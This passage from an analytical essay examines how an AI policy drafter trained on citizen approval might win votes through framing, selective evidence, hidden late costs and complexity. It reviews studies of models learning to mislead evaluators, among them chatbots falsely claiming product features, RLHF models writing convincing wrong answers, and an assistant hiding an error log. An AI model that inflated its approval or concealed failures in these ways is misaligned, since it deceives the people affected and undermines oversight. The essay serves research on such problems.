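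The study also measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. Donating involves a small amount of real money, but it is a different kind of choice from accepting thirty years of borrowing. None of these AI studies measured real votes.

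The effects fade considerably. In the 2025 British study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and the commentary on Lin and colleagues puts the figure at about a third. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. They found no lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months.

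The fading of persuasion's effects doesn't help a city much if the city's only vote comes early. A drafter needs residents' support on day thirty, when some of the effect of a conversation on day one would probably remain. If residents returned to their original opinion within a year, they would still have twenty-nine years of repayments left.

These experiments probably overstate what a drafter could do in practice. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few residents would spend that long discussing a pumping station without being paid. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and the results may not carry over to real politics. Suspicion may also protect people, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots lose some influence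 when people see them as partisan. A city's own drafter might not arouse that suspicion, particularly if the city presents it as a neutral expert.

### How honest evidence can mislead careful residents

Framing works partly because people read quickly, but control over the evidence can sway even residents who read everything and reason perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who will convict only if the defendant is probably guilty. The prosecutor has to report the result of his investigation honestly, but because he chooses how to investigate, he can still raise the rate of convictions above the rate of guilt.

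The same arithmetic applies to flood plans. Suppose that 30 of every 100 plans are good, that residents know this, and that they approve a plan only if they think it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. They would reject all 100 plans if they had no further information, and approve the 30 good ones if they had a perfect assessment. Now suppose the drafter designs an impact assessment that gives a favourable result to every good plan and to three in seven of the bad ones. Then 30 of the 70 bad plans get a favourable result, along with the 30 good ones. A resident who sees a favourable result correctly concludes that the plan has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and approves it.

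| What residents learn | Plans approved | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether each plan is good | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| The drafter's assessment | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Approval has doubled compared with the perfect assessment, and all the additional plans are bad. A threshold of 50 per cent makes sense if a bad plan does as much harm as a good plan does good. On that assumption, the harm from the 30 bad plans cancels the benefit from the 30 good ones, and residents are no better off than if they had rejected everything unread. (If several of the resulting choices leave them indifferent, the model assumes that they approve.)

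The drafter could get such a result by choosing the size of the simulated flood. Every sound embankment survives a moderate flood, and so do some unsound ones. A larger flood would expose more of the unsound ones, while a smaller flood would expose too few for residents to trust a favourable result. The drafter wants the smallest flood that would still persuade residents to approve if the embankment survived it.

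The drafter can't get more than 60 approvals here, because at least half of the approved plans must be good and there are only 30 good plans. In general, if a share p of plans is good and residents require confidence t, where t is greater than p, the drafter can get at most p/t of its plans approved. If residents required 75 per cent confidence, 40 plans would pass, 10 of them bad. Residents therefore gain by requiring more confidence than the stakes alone would justify, provided the drafter knows they will.

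The model assumes that residents know how the drafter designed the assessment, and that the drafter publishes the result whatever it is. Real residents wouldn't know that three in seven bad plans pass. If they took every favourable result at face value, the drafter could choose a test that no plan fails and get all 100 approved. A real drafter, though, might not know residents' threshold or be able to tune a test so precisely. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, call this kind of influence strategic experimentation and think it is widespread in economics and politics.

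Votes create a further opportunity, because the drafter has to persuade only a majority. Suppose a plan will protect one of three equally large neighbourhoods, and each is equally likely to be chosen. Residents of the protected neighbourhood will each gain 3 points, and everyone else will lose 2 through higher taxes. Without more information, residents would reject the plan, since each expects to lose a third of a point. If they knew which neighbourhood it would protect, the other two would vote it down.

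But the drafter could publish a study that names only one of the two unprotected neighbourhoods, chosen at random. Residents of the other two neighbourhoods would then each have an even chance of protection, so they would expect to gain half a point and would outvote the named neighbourhood. Every such plan would pass, although each does more harm than good. A single rational judge can always ignore unhelpful evidence, so the prosecutor can't leave the judge worse off than with no evidence. But Alonso and Câmara showed in a separate 2016 paper that a politician who designs public evidence can leave a majority of voters worse off.

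### Giving residents a second source

The obvious remedy for all three problems is information that the drafter doesn't control. Someone else can restate the 74 per cent as 26 per cent, point out the loan, or simulate the severe flood.

Oregon has tried something like this for its referendums. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, 24 randomly selected citizens spend five days studying a ballot measure and hearing testimony from both sides. They write a statement of the main arguments for and against, which the state includes in the voters' pamphlet it mails to every household, according to Democracy Fund, an American foundation. The panel has no stake in whether the measure passes, so it has little reason to favour one framing.

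The statements seem to affect voters who read them. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018) describes an online experiment in which reading one changed Oregonians' knowledge of the issue, how they weighed competing values, and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey also found that using the statement was associated with voting choices, though some of its other results were mixed. *Vicarious Deliberation*, also on the 2010 review, found that Oregonians appreciated having neutral information. This is decent evidence that independent statements inform people, but weaker evidence that they lead to better policy, since showing that would require knowing how the measures turned out.

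Many voters also never hear of the review. Democracy Fund reports that just under half of Oregon voters were aware of the panel's statements in autumn 2012. Funding and trust also limit the reviews. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, Oregon's reviews relied on private funding, and focus groups in Massachusetts, which ran a pilot in 2016, wanted more detail about how the process worked before they would trust it.

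An AI drafter would make panels much harder to sustain, because it could write measures far faster than panels can review them. A panel of 24 people working for five days uses 120 days of citizens' time on one measure, while the US Department of Transportation hoped to draft a rule in 20 minutes. A city could hold panels only for its most important plans, or let the drafter submit only as many plans as panels can review. The first option leaves measures that get little public attention, where wording probably matters most, without any independent statement.

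A panel also needs evidence of its own. If it sees only the drafter's simulation of a moderate flood, it can describe that simulation more fairly, but it can't tell residents what a severe flood would do. The city would need to pay for separate tests, and a mediocre test might achieve nothing. Suppose an independent test passes every good plan and catches half of the bad ones, regardless of the drafter's own result. The drafter can then loosen its own assessment so that 60 of the 70 bad plans get a favourable result. The independent test catches 30 of those, and residents again approve 60 plans, half of them bad.

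In this example, the independent test helps only if it catches more than four in seven of the bad plans. If it caught 80 per cent of them, 14 bad plans would get through alongside the 30 good ones, even if the drafter's assessment gave residents no information.

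## Why do policies with late costs pass review?

Even a resident with a complete and honest account of a plan must vote before most of its costs arrive. Suppose the drafter finds a new way to fund part of the flood plan. A parking company pays the city 10 million a year for three years. In return, it keeps the income from the riverside car parks in years 4 to 15, when the city would otherwise have earned 4 million a year from them. The city receives 30 million and gives up 48 million, so it ends up 18 million worse off. But a resident who looks only five years ahead counts 30 million of income and 8 million of losses, and sees a gain of 22 million.

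The deal could still be good, because people can reasonably prefer money now to money later. Economists express this preference as a discount rate. At 5 per cent, 105 next year is worth the same as 100 today.

| How a resident counts | Result (millions) |
|---|---|
| First five years only, no discounting | +22 |
| All fifteen years, no discounting | −18 |
| All fifteen years at 5 per cent | −3 |
| All fifteen years at 10 per cent | +4 |

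The deal breaks even at a rate of about 6.8 per cent. A resident with expensive debts might well discount at 10 per cent, and a drafter that offers her the car-park deal is giving her what she wants. A resident who never thought about year 6 hasn't made any such choice, and the drafter gains his vote because of what he overlooked. Both votes look the same in the count. The city could probably tell them apart by showing residents the figures for every year and asking again, since the impatient resident would still say yes. (Some of the people who will pay in year 12 are now children, so even the impatience of today's voters doesn't fully settle the matter.)

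A drafter that optimises for approval has no incentive to distinguish one kind of resident from another. How much approval it could gain by delaying costs depends on how much weight voters give to the future.

### How shortsighted are voters?

The best-known evidence comes from disaster spending. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, county by county. They estimate that raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, gained it no detectable votes, even though they estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. Over this period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

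Healy and Malhotra's own tests don't favour shortsightedness as the explanation. The effects were about the same whether they counted spending in the last year before an election or in the last three. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but did not respond to relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris. A drafter that learned from these voters might include a cheque for every household in the flood plan.

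Newer studies find much more support for prevention. *The politics of disaster prevention* (2026) reports that most Americans back it, even when it means higher taxes or cuts to other programmes, and that election results suggest they vote accordingly. Participants in the experiment in *Prevention or relief?* (2026) didn't support relief more than prevention. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators typically misjudge the public on this point.

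These findings don't necessarily contradict the older one. People may favour flood defences when someone asks about them and still give a president no credit for defences they never noticed. Citizen review also involves asking residents directly about a particular plan, so the newer surveys are probably the better guide to it.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) studied a case very close to the flood plan. They told 2,618 Americans that their local government wanted to build a dam on a river that flooded once every ten years, and asked how they would vote in a referendum. In the cheapest version, the dam cost $2 million and reduced flood damage by about $20 million. Most people who saw this version leaned towards voting for it, but more than 30 per cent were opposed or indifferent. Living through a disaster had no consistent effect on people's views.

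In a separate question, Bechtel and Mannino asked people to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Some first read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more than people who hadn't, a fairly small shift for such a large claimed saving.

Voters have also accepted early costs in real ballots. In June 2016, nine counties around San Francisco Bay voted on a twenty-year tax of $12 a year on each property to restore wetlands and protect the shore from flooding. The measure needed two-thirds of the vote and got about 70 per cent. The tax was small, but residents agreed to pay it before they saw the benefits.

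### Doubt or impatience

When people do discount future benefits, it may be more because they doubt the benefits will arrive than because they value them less. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) describes a 2008 experiment on Social Security, the US public pension system. Americans read about a reform that would raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent a funding crisis later. Some were told the crisis was five years away, and others forty. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) reports that support was nearly 20 per cent higher for the five-year version.

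Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that impatience caused the gap. Timing mattered only to people with little trust in government, and it mattered less when the researchers described the reform as a "simple matter of bookkeeping". People seem to have worried that a long plan would go wrong, or that later politicians would spend the money on something else. Jacobs and Matthews also suggest that Healy and Malhotra found no effect of timing because the spending periods in their study differed by only two years.

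Bechtel and Mannino's results suggest the opposite, since people who described themselves as patient were more willing to support the dam. But *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that the standard questions about patience tend to measure attitudes to risk as well as attitudes to time. Bechtel and Mannino's measure of patience may therefore partly reflect people's willingness to believe that the dam will work.

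If doubt is the main cause, a drafter can raise approval for a slow but worthwhile plan by giving residents good reasons to trust it. Jacobs and Matthews found in later studies that people were more willing to pay higher taxes if the law reserved the money for a specific purpose. But a drafter could also raise approval by falsely describing a plan as simple bookkeeping.

Residents also have more reason to doubt late benefits than some late costs. Future politicians can cancel a promised park, but the parking company will have a contract. A resident who discounts everything in the distant future equally will underestimate a loss that is close to certain. The Social Security experiment varied only when the benefits would arrive, so it doesn't show whether people make this mistake.

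### Costs that some voters never hear about

Public pensions are a closer match for the car-park deal, because governments promise them now and pay for them decades later. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2014), in *Shrouded Costs of Government*, model elections in which politicians compete by promising wages and pensions to public employees. Voters hear less about pensions than about wages. Public employees hear more about both than other taxpayers do, and the gap is wider for pensions. Politicians in the model therefore promise pensions so large that employees would be better off with higher wages and smaller pensions at the same total cost.

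The uninformed taxpayers in this model correctly guess that pensions will be generous, but they can't reward a politician for cutting a promise they never heard about. The same would apply to a flood plan with a hidden cost. Residents might rightly suspect that every plan contains one, but they wouldn't know if a drafter removed it, so removing it would win no extra approval.

That result comes from a model, and Glaeser and Ponzetto have only limited data to support it. They compare two states that control local pensions centrally, Massachusetts and Ohio, with two that leave more to local governments, California and Pennsylvania. Pensions seem somewhat less generous under central control, perhaps because the media pay more attention to state pensions than to local ones. Glaeser and Ponzetto are cautious about drawing conclusions from four states, which also differ in many other ways.

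### A shopping assistant that learned from first impressions

The clearest experiment on late costs in AI training is in *RLHS*, where Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who wanted, say, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of each of three televisions, but the customer had to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, before the television arrives.

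Such a rating depends on what Liang and colleagues call foresight value, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the customer thinks each one is after the conversation. Hindsight value is the same kind of average, but its probabilities come from a separate model of the world, and the chatbot's statements don't affect them.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot makes her 90 per cent sure that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. A chatbot trained on foresight values can raise its score by recommending a better television or by making the customer more optimistic about a bad one. If it is trained on hindsight values, its words affect the score only through what she buys.

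Liang and colleagues also gave each purchase a true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. The table gives the results for one small language model, Llama-2-7B, after reinforcement learning, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

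| What the feedback was based on | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Outcomes simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In the first row, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell well below zero. Nearly all of those customers were delighted, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Simulated outcomes made customers less satisfied but left them better off. Satisfaction and true utility also diverged when Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses.

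Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played all the customers in training, gave the feedback and simulated most of the outcomes. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with people's in ten scenarios, using 30 people for each. Its preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its actions, such as buying or leaving, matched people's 95 per cent of the time. These results are reassuring for simple shopping decisions, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

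They then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people. These used a different model, Llama-3-8B, trained directly on preferences.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the choice (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings hardly differed, although one served people far worse. A city that compared two drafters by citizen approval on day thirty could easily miss a similar difference. But the study's purchases were imaginary and participants took about five minutes, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to years of lost parking income.

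### Would hindsight work for a flood plan?

The drafter could learn from the ratings of residents who had first seen a simulation of the plan's results. For the car-park deal, they would see three years of income followed by twelve years of losses. Nobody seems to have tried this with public policy.

One difficulty is that the simulation may have to run far ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N periods of results, a comparison between two options can be wrong by at most γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ). Here R is the difference between the best and worst possible result in any period, and γ is the value today of 1 received in the next period. The possible error shrinks quickly if people care little about the distant future. But with a discount rate of 5 per cent, and yearly results anywhere between −4 million and 10 million, evaluators would need to see about 90 years of results to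 guarantee the right verdict on a deal that loses 3 million. The formula allows for costs that go on forever, so it greatly overstates the hindsight needed for a deal that ends in year 15, though whether it does so for an embankment is less clear.

The simulator also has to be good enough. In the shopping experiment, it only had to check whether a television had the right feature. A flood simulator has to predict rainfall, pump wear and how well future officials will maintain the pumps. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes needn't encourage deception, because the chatbot can't change those mistakes by what it tells the customer. Their results with the weaker simulator support this.

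A policy drafter has more room to exploit those mistakes because it also designs the plans that the simulator evaluates. If the simulator underestimates the damage from poor maintenance, a drafter that tries thousands of plans will probably find one that skimps on maintenance and still scores very well. The language models in Gao and colleagues' experiments similarly exploited errors in a reward model. Simulated hindsight could therefore stop a drafter from gaining by raising false hopes, but still reward it for finding weaknesses in the simulator. The city would at least need someone other than the drafter to build and run the simulator, and would have to limit how often the drafter could practise on it.

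Liang and colleagues also report a failure that would be hard to avoid in a city. A customer wanted a cheap dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot, which had been trained on simulated outcomes, recommended one for $950 and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. In the training simulation, customers saw only how their own purchase turned out, so they couldn't tell that they had missed a better option. Residents likewise see the results of the plan they accepted, but not what would have happened under a plan the drafter never showed them.

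Judging a policy by its real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, and voters who have lived with a policy have better evidence than those who have only read about it. But real outcomes come after enactment, sometimes long after. If residents keep a running total of the car-park money, the deal is still 2 million ahead after ten years and first shows a loss in year 11. By then the city may have used the same drafter for dozens of other plans.

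### Sunset clauses, second votes and budget scores

Governments already have ways to make people review a policy again or consider its later effects. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless someone renews it. This could work well for the flood plan's ban on new building, because the ban stops doing harm once it lapses. It would do little about the car parks, since the city would already have taken the 30 million and signed the contract. If the contract let the city cancel in year 4, no sensible company would pay that much in advance.

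Sunset clauses can also hide costs. In 2001, the US Congress passed large tax cuts that were due to expire at the end of 2010. It included the expiry date partly because a Senate rule makes it hard to pass a budget bill by simple majority if the bill adds to deficits after the period it covers. The expiry date also lowered the official cost of the cuts. Congress later extended them, then made most of them permanent in January 2013.

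Congress did something similar with the 2017 tax cuts. Many of them were due to expire after 2025, which made them look cheaper when they passed. When Congress extended them in July 2025, its independent scorekeeper, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimated that the new law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate leaders preferred a baseline that assumed the expiring cuts would continue anyway, so that extending them appeared to cost nothing.

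A scheduled second vote has a similar weakness if the drafter knows the date, because a drafter that expects a vote in year 5 can put the costs in year 6. The car-park deal, for example, is 22 million ahead after five years. The city might do better to let an auditor choose the date, or to draw it by lot. Even then, residents who reject the deal can't recover the parking income without breaking the contract.

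In independent fiscal scoring, experts estimate a policy's costs before anyone votes, but they will miss late costs if the estimate doesn't cover the years when those costs arise. The CBO's standard estimates cover ten years, over which the car-park deal would show a profit of 2 million.

The US health-care law of 2010 created a voluntary insurance scheme for long-term care called CLASS. Members had to pay premiums for five years before they could claim, so the ten-year estimate showed the scheme reducing deficits by about $70 billion. That figure helped the law's official score, even though the Congressional Budget Office also warned that the scheme would add to deficits in later decades. The government abandoned CLASS in 2011 because it couldn't find a way to make it pay for itself.

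Governments can also give the scorekeeper plans they are unlikely to carry out. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility must base its forecasts on the government's stated policy. For more than a decade after 2011, that policy included regular rises in fuel duty, which ministers kept cancelling. So the forecasts included tax revenue that the government never collected.

A stronger rule would make the city set money aside for a late cost as soon as it takes the cost on. In Glaeser and Ponzetto's model, such a rule leads to smaller pensions. If the city's savings earned 5 per cent a year, it would need about 30.6 million today to cover the parking income lost under the car-park deal, but the company's three payments would be worth only 27.2 million. The city would have to ask residents for the other 3.4 million immediately, so they would see part of the late cost as a bill before they voted.

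But the size of the bill depends on what the city assumes its savings will earn. If it assumes 10 per cent, the company's payments appear to cover all the losses and leave 4 million over. A drafter who can choose the rate can therefore choose one at which no bill appears. Glaeser and Ponzetto cite research arguing that American states and localities have underestimated their pension shortfalls by trillions of dollars through assumptions of this kind.

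## What happens when citizens cannot check a provision?

Printing the discount rate in the summary wouldn't help much, because few residents could say whether 5 or 10 per cent is reasonable. The rate is a hard-to-evaluate provision, a part of a proposal whose effects reviewers can't judge with the time and knowledge they have. A flood plan could contain many others.

### Definitions, delegated powers, bundles and length

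Some provisions are hard to evaluate because a technical definition decides who they cover. The plan might compensate "materially exposed" homes, which an annex defines as those with a ground floor less than 30 centimetres above the modelled level of a once-in-a-century flood. If the drafter changes 30 to 10, half a street could drop out of the scheme. A resident would need the flood model and the height of her ground floor to find out whether the scheme covers her, and most people in exposed homes will probably assume that it does.

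A provision can also leave a decision for later. The plan might let the city's flood office "set a reasonable annual charge on protected properties by regulation". Residents can't work out the charge from the plan because nobody has decided it yet. If the office later uses the same drafter to write the regulation, and regulations don't go to citizen review, residents never get a vote on the charge. The most sweeping clauses of this kind, which British lawyers call Henry VIII powers, let ministers change acts of parliament by regulation.

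Bundling works even on residents who understand every word of the plan. Suppose each household gains 3 points from the riverside park and loses 2 from the car-park contract. If residents could vote on them separately, they would accept the park, refuse the contract and gain 3. But they can't amend the plan, so they have to choose between a gain of 1 and nothing. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can get voters to accept a larger budget than they want. In 2018, Floridians voted on a single constitutional amendment that banned both offshore oil drilling and vaping in indoor workplaces. About 69 per cent approved it, but we can't tell from the result how many of them wanted the vaping ban.

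A plan may also be too long to check. A resident who reads 250 words a minute would need 20 hours to read a plan of 300,000 words, and an AI system can write that much very cheaply. Professionals also miss things when they have too much to read. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt-collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor by default. The files averaged about 55 pages, and the court's attorneys had about four minutes for each case. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

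### Why selection favours buried faults

A drafter can end up with provisions like these without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it writes 100 flood plans, each with one fault. Half the faults are obvious, and residents catch 90 per cent of them. The other half are deep in the annexes, and residents catch 10 per cent. If residents reject every plan in which they find a fault, they approve 5 plans with obvious faults and 45 with buried ones. So 90 per cent of the approved plans have buried faults, compared with half of the proposed plans.

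Suppose the drafter learns from its successes, so that its next 100 plans have the same mix of faults as the plans that passed. Residents will approve 82 of them, and about 89 of the following 100. Because the approval rate has risen from 50 to 89 per cent, the city could easily conclude that its drafter was getting better at flood protection, although every plan still has a fault.

If the drafter can also write faultless plans, selection favours them only weakly over plans with buried faults. A faultless plan passes ten times as often as one with an obvious fault, but only a ninth more often than one with a buried fault. That small advantage could disappear if the buried fault saves money that the drafter can spend on a bigger park.

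### When complexity pays

Difficult language seems to keep people from voting on ballot questions. In *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off* (2011), Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey compared statewide ballot questions in the United States and found that voters skipped a question more often when it was harder to read. Difficult language doesn't necessarily help the question's author, though. Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan argued in *Demanding Choices* (1998) that voters who are unsure about a measure tend to vote no, which would give its author a reason to write clearly.

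Under some voting rules, a drafter benefits when residents give up on reading a plan. Suppose that of 1,000 residents, 300 understand the flood plan and vote against it, 100 vote for it, and 600 give up on page three and don't vote. If the city counts only votes cast, the plan fails by three to one. If rejection takes a majority of all residents, the plan becomes law, because the 300 votes against it fall short of the 501 needed.

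*The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) presents an economic model of a similar situation. A designer proposes a product, and another person accepts or rejects it. The designer chooses the product's quality and its complexity, meaning how hard it is for the other person to learn about its quality. One of the paper's examples is a policymaker who needs voters to approve a policy.

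In the model, products become more complex but also better when the designer's interests are closer to those of the person deciding, so a complex product isn't necessarily a bad one. Higher demand or less competition among designers makes products more complex and worse.

Whether a drafter prefers a simple or a complex plan may depend on what residents would do if they learned nothing more about it. If they would reject it, the drafter needs them to investigate, and so has a reason to keep the plan simple. If they would approve it, further investigation can only lose votes, so a complex plan is safer for the drafter. Residents are inclined to approve when they trust the drafter, perhaps for good reason, but also when a flood has just filled their basements and they want any plan at all.

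Residents can therefore learn little about whether a plan is good from the fact that its annex is long, and flood protection is complicated. If the city rejected all complex plans, it would probably lose some of its best ones. Still, a city with only one drafter has no competition, and a lack of competition is one of the conditions that Asriyan and colleagues associate with complex, low-quality proposals.

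### Wrong answers that pass a three-minute check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to this problem. The researchers trained two language models on a proxy for human approval, then asked people to find the models' mistakes. Each model had about 7 billion parameters and was far weaker than today's leading systems.

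One model answered questions about passages several thousand words long by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and people had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked, during which they could run the code and write their own tests. The judges were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who could program in Python. They earned more money for correct judgements.

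Wen and colleagues didn't intend to reward misleading answers. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained to imitate human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that human judges mostly ran a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
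|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the models' gain in approval was unearned. The share of wrong answers that people approved, known as the false positive rate, rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The judges tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

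When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and gave answers with fewer contradictions. Some of their arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so judges relied on tests instead of following the logic. It also made fewer of the mistakes that judges usually looked for first. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent, but its error was much easier to find.

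A method for detecting flawed programs from a model's internal activity also failed. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write bad code, but did little better than guessing on this model.

### A flaw in the experiment

These results look less secure than they once did. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage the questions were about. The language model usually received only a short piece of it. In their check, GPT-4o judged 86 to 88 per cent of the questions impossible to answer from that piece. Without the text it needs, a model can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to be convincing.

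Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward, this time giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original set-up. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

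The critics reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, they found a less severe problem: the model saw incomplete problem descriptions about a third of the time. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often lack full information too. The objection is strong against the experiment's claim to show what ordinary AI training does, because a developer would normally want the reward model to see the facts.

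The flaw is quite realistic for the flood plan, though. Residents who vote on an embankment without understanding the hydrology are much like a reward model that was never given the passage, and a drafter that learns from their votes gets little reward for sound hydrology. The corrected experiment suggests that the same drafter would learn to do good work on the parts residents can check.

Nobody seems to have repeated the human tests with a newer model, but a newer model has been tested with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve maths problems, with a weaker model deciding whether each answer was right. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, so the problem at least isn't confined to small models from 2023.

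### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account of why this happens. It covers evaluators who see only part of what an AI did and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. In one example, an AI assistant fails to install some software and hides the error message. The user sees a clean log and gives the assistant a good rating.

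The same thing could happen with the flood plan. Suppose the drafter commissions a survey and learns that the ground under the embankment is weak. It can add deeper foundations, which would make the plan worth 1 point to residents after the extra cost. The original design is worth −10, and residents would reject it if they saw the survey. But the drafter can keep that design and not mention the survey. Residents then think there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody did a survey, in which case the plan would be worth 4 on average, and a 20 per cent chance that the drafter left out a bad result. They value the plan at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2, so it scores higher at review than the safer design, though it leaves them 11 points worse off than that design would.

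Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The AI's behaviour makes evaluators overestimate it by more than they would overestimate the best behaviour, and so earns a higher rating. The deeper foundations would have won here if residents had been more suspicious and put the chance of a missing survey above about 21 per cent.

But suspicion causes its own problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. Suppose the ground is sound and the plan is worth 10, but residents give the drafter's one-line assurance only an even chance of being true, and so value the plan at 0. The drafter can convince them by drilling test holes every few metres in front of an audience. This raises residents' estimate from 0 to 6, but lowers the plan's real value from 10 to 6. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done,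 leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In a city where residents have a veto, the drilling may still be worthwhile, because a sound plan has no benefit if they reject it.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that when standard RLHF prefers a suboptimal behaviour to an optimal one, the preferred behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and that the same events always look the same to evaluators. It doesn't cover an AI that reports on its own work, as the drafter does when it writes the summary. Writing the summary probably gives the drafter even more room to mislead.

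Lang and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, which takes into account what evaluators couldn't see when they gave their ratings. In four toy problems, it found the best action in three, while ordinary training failed in all four. To use it, the city would need to know what residents assume when the plan doesn't mention a survey. Sometimes even that wouldn't be enough, because two very different sets of preferences would produce exactly the same votes.

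### Help from AI critics and debate

An AI critic could help residents review the plan by reading all 300,000 words and pointing out the cutoff in the annex. Two AI systems could also argue for and against the plan while residents judge the exchange, a method AI safety researchers call debate.

In the test closest to reading a legal plan, Worledge and colleagues asked 66 law students to check debt-collection files against seven legal requirements. Some students had an AI assistant that gave a verdict on each requirement and quoted the relevant part of the file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9 per cent less time. The assistant was most useful for facts that would otherwise have required searching many pages. Students caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong verdict where students without the assistant had answered correctly.

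A resident could use a similar tool to find out whether the compensation scheme covers her home. It would be less useful for judging the estimate of a once-in-a-century flood, because the plan's text cannot show whether that estimate is right.

How an assistant presents its findings also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to fact-check sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. People working alone were right about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who saw only the AI's search results and quoted evidence. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, with no clear difference overall. Showing them two opposing cases side by side didn't help either. After people had practised the task, even the evidence stopped helping, and the full output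 with the AI's confidence made them less accurate. A critic for the flood plan should therefore probably show residents the page and let them draw their own conclusions, at least at first.

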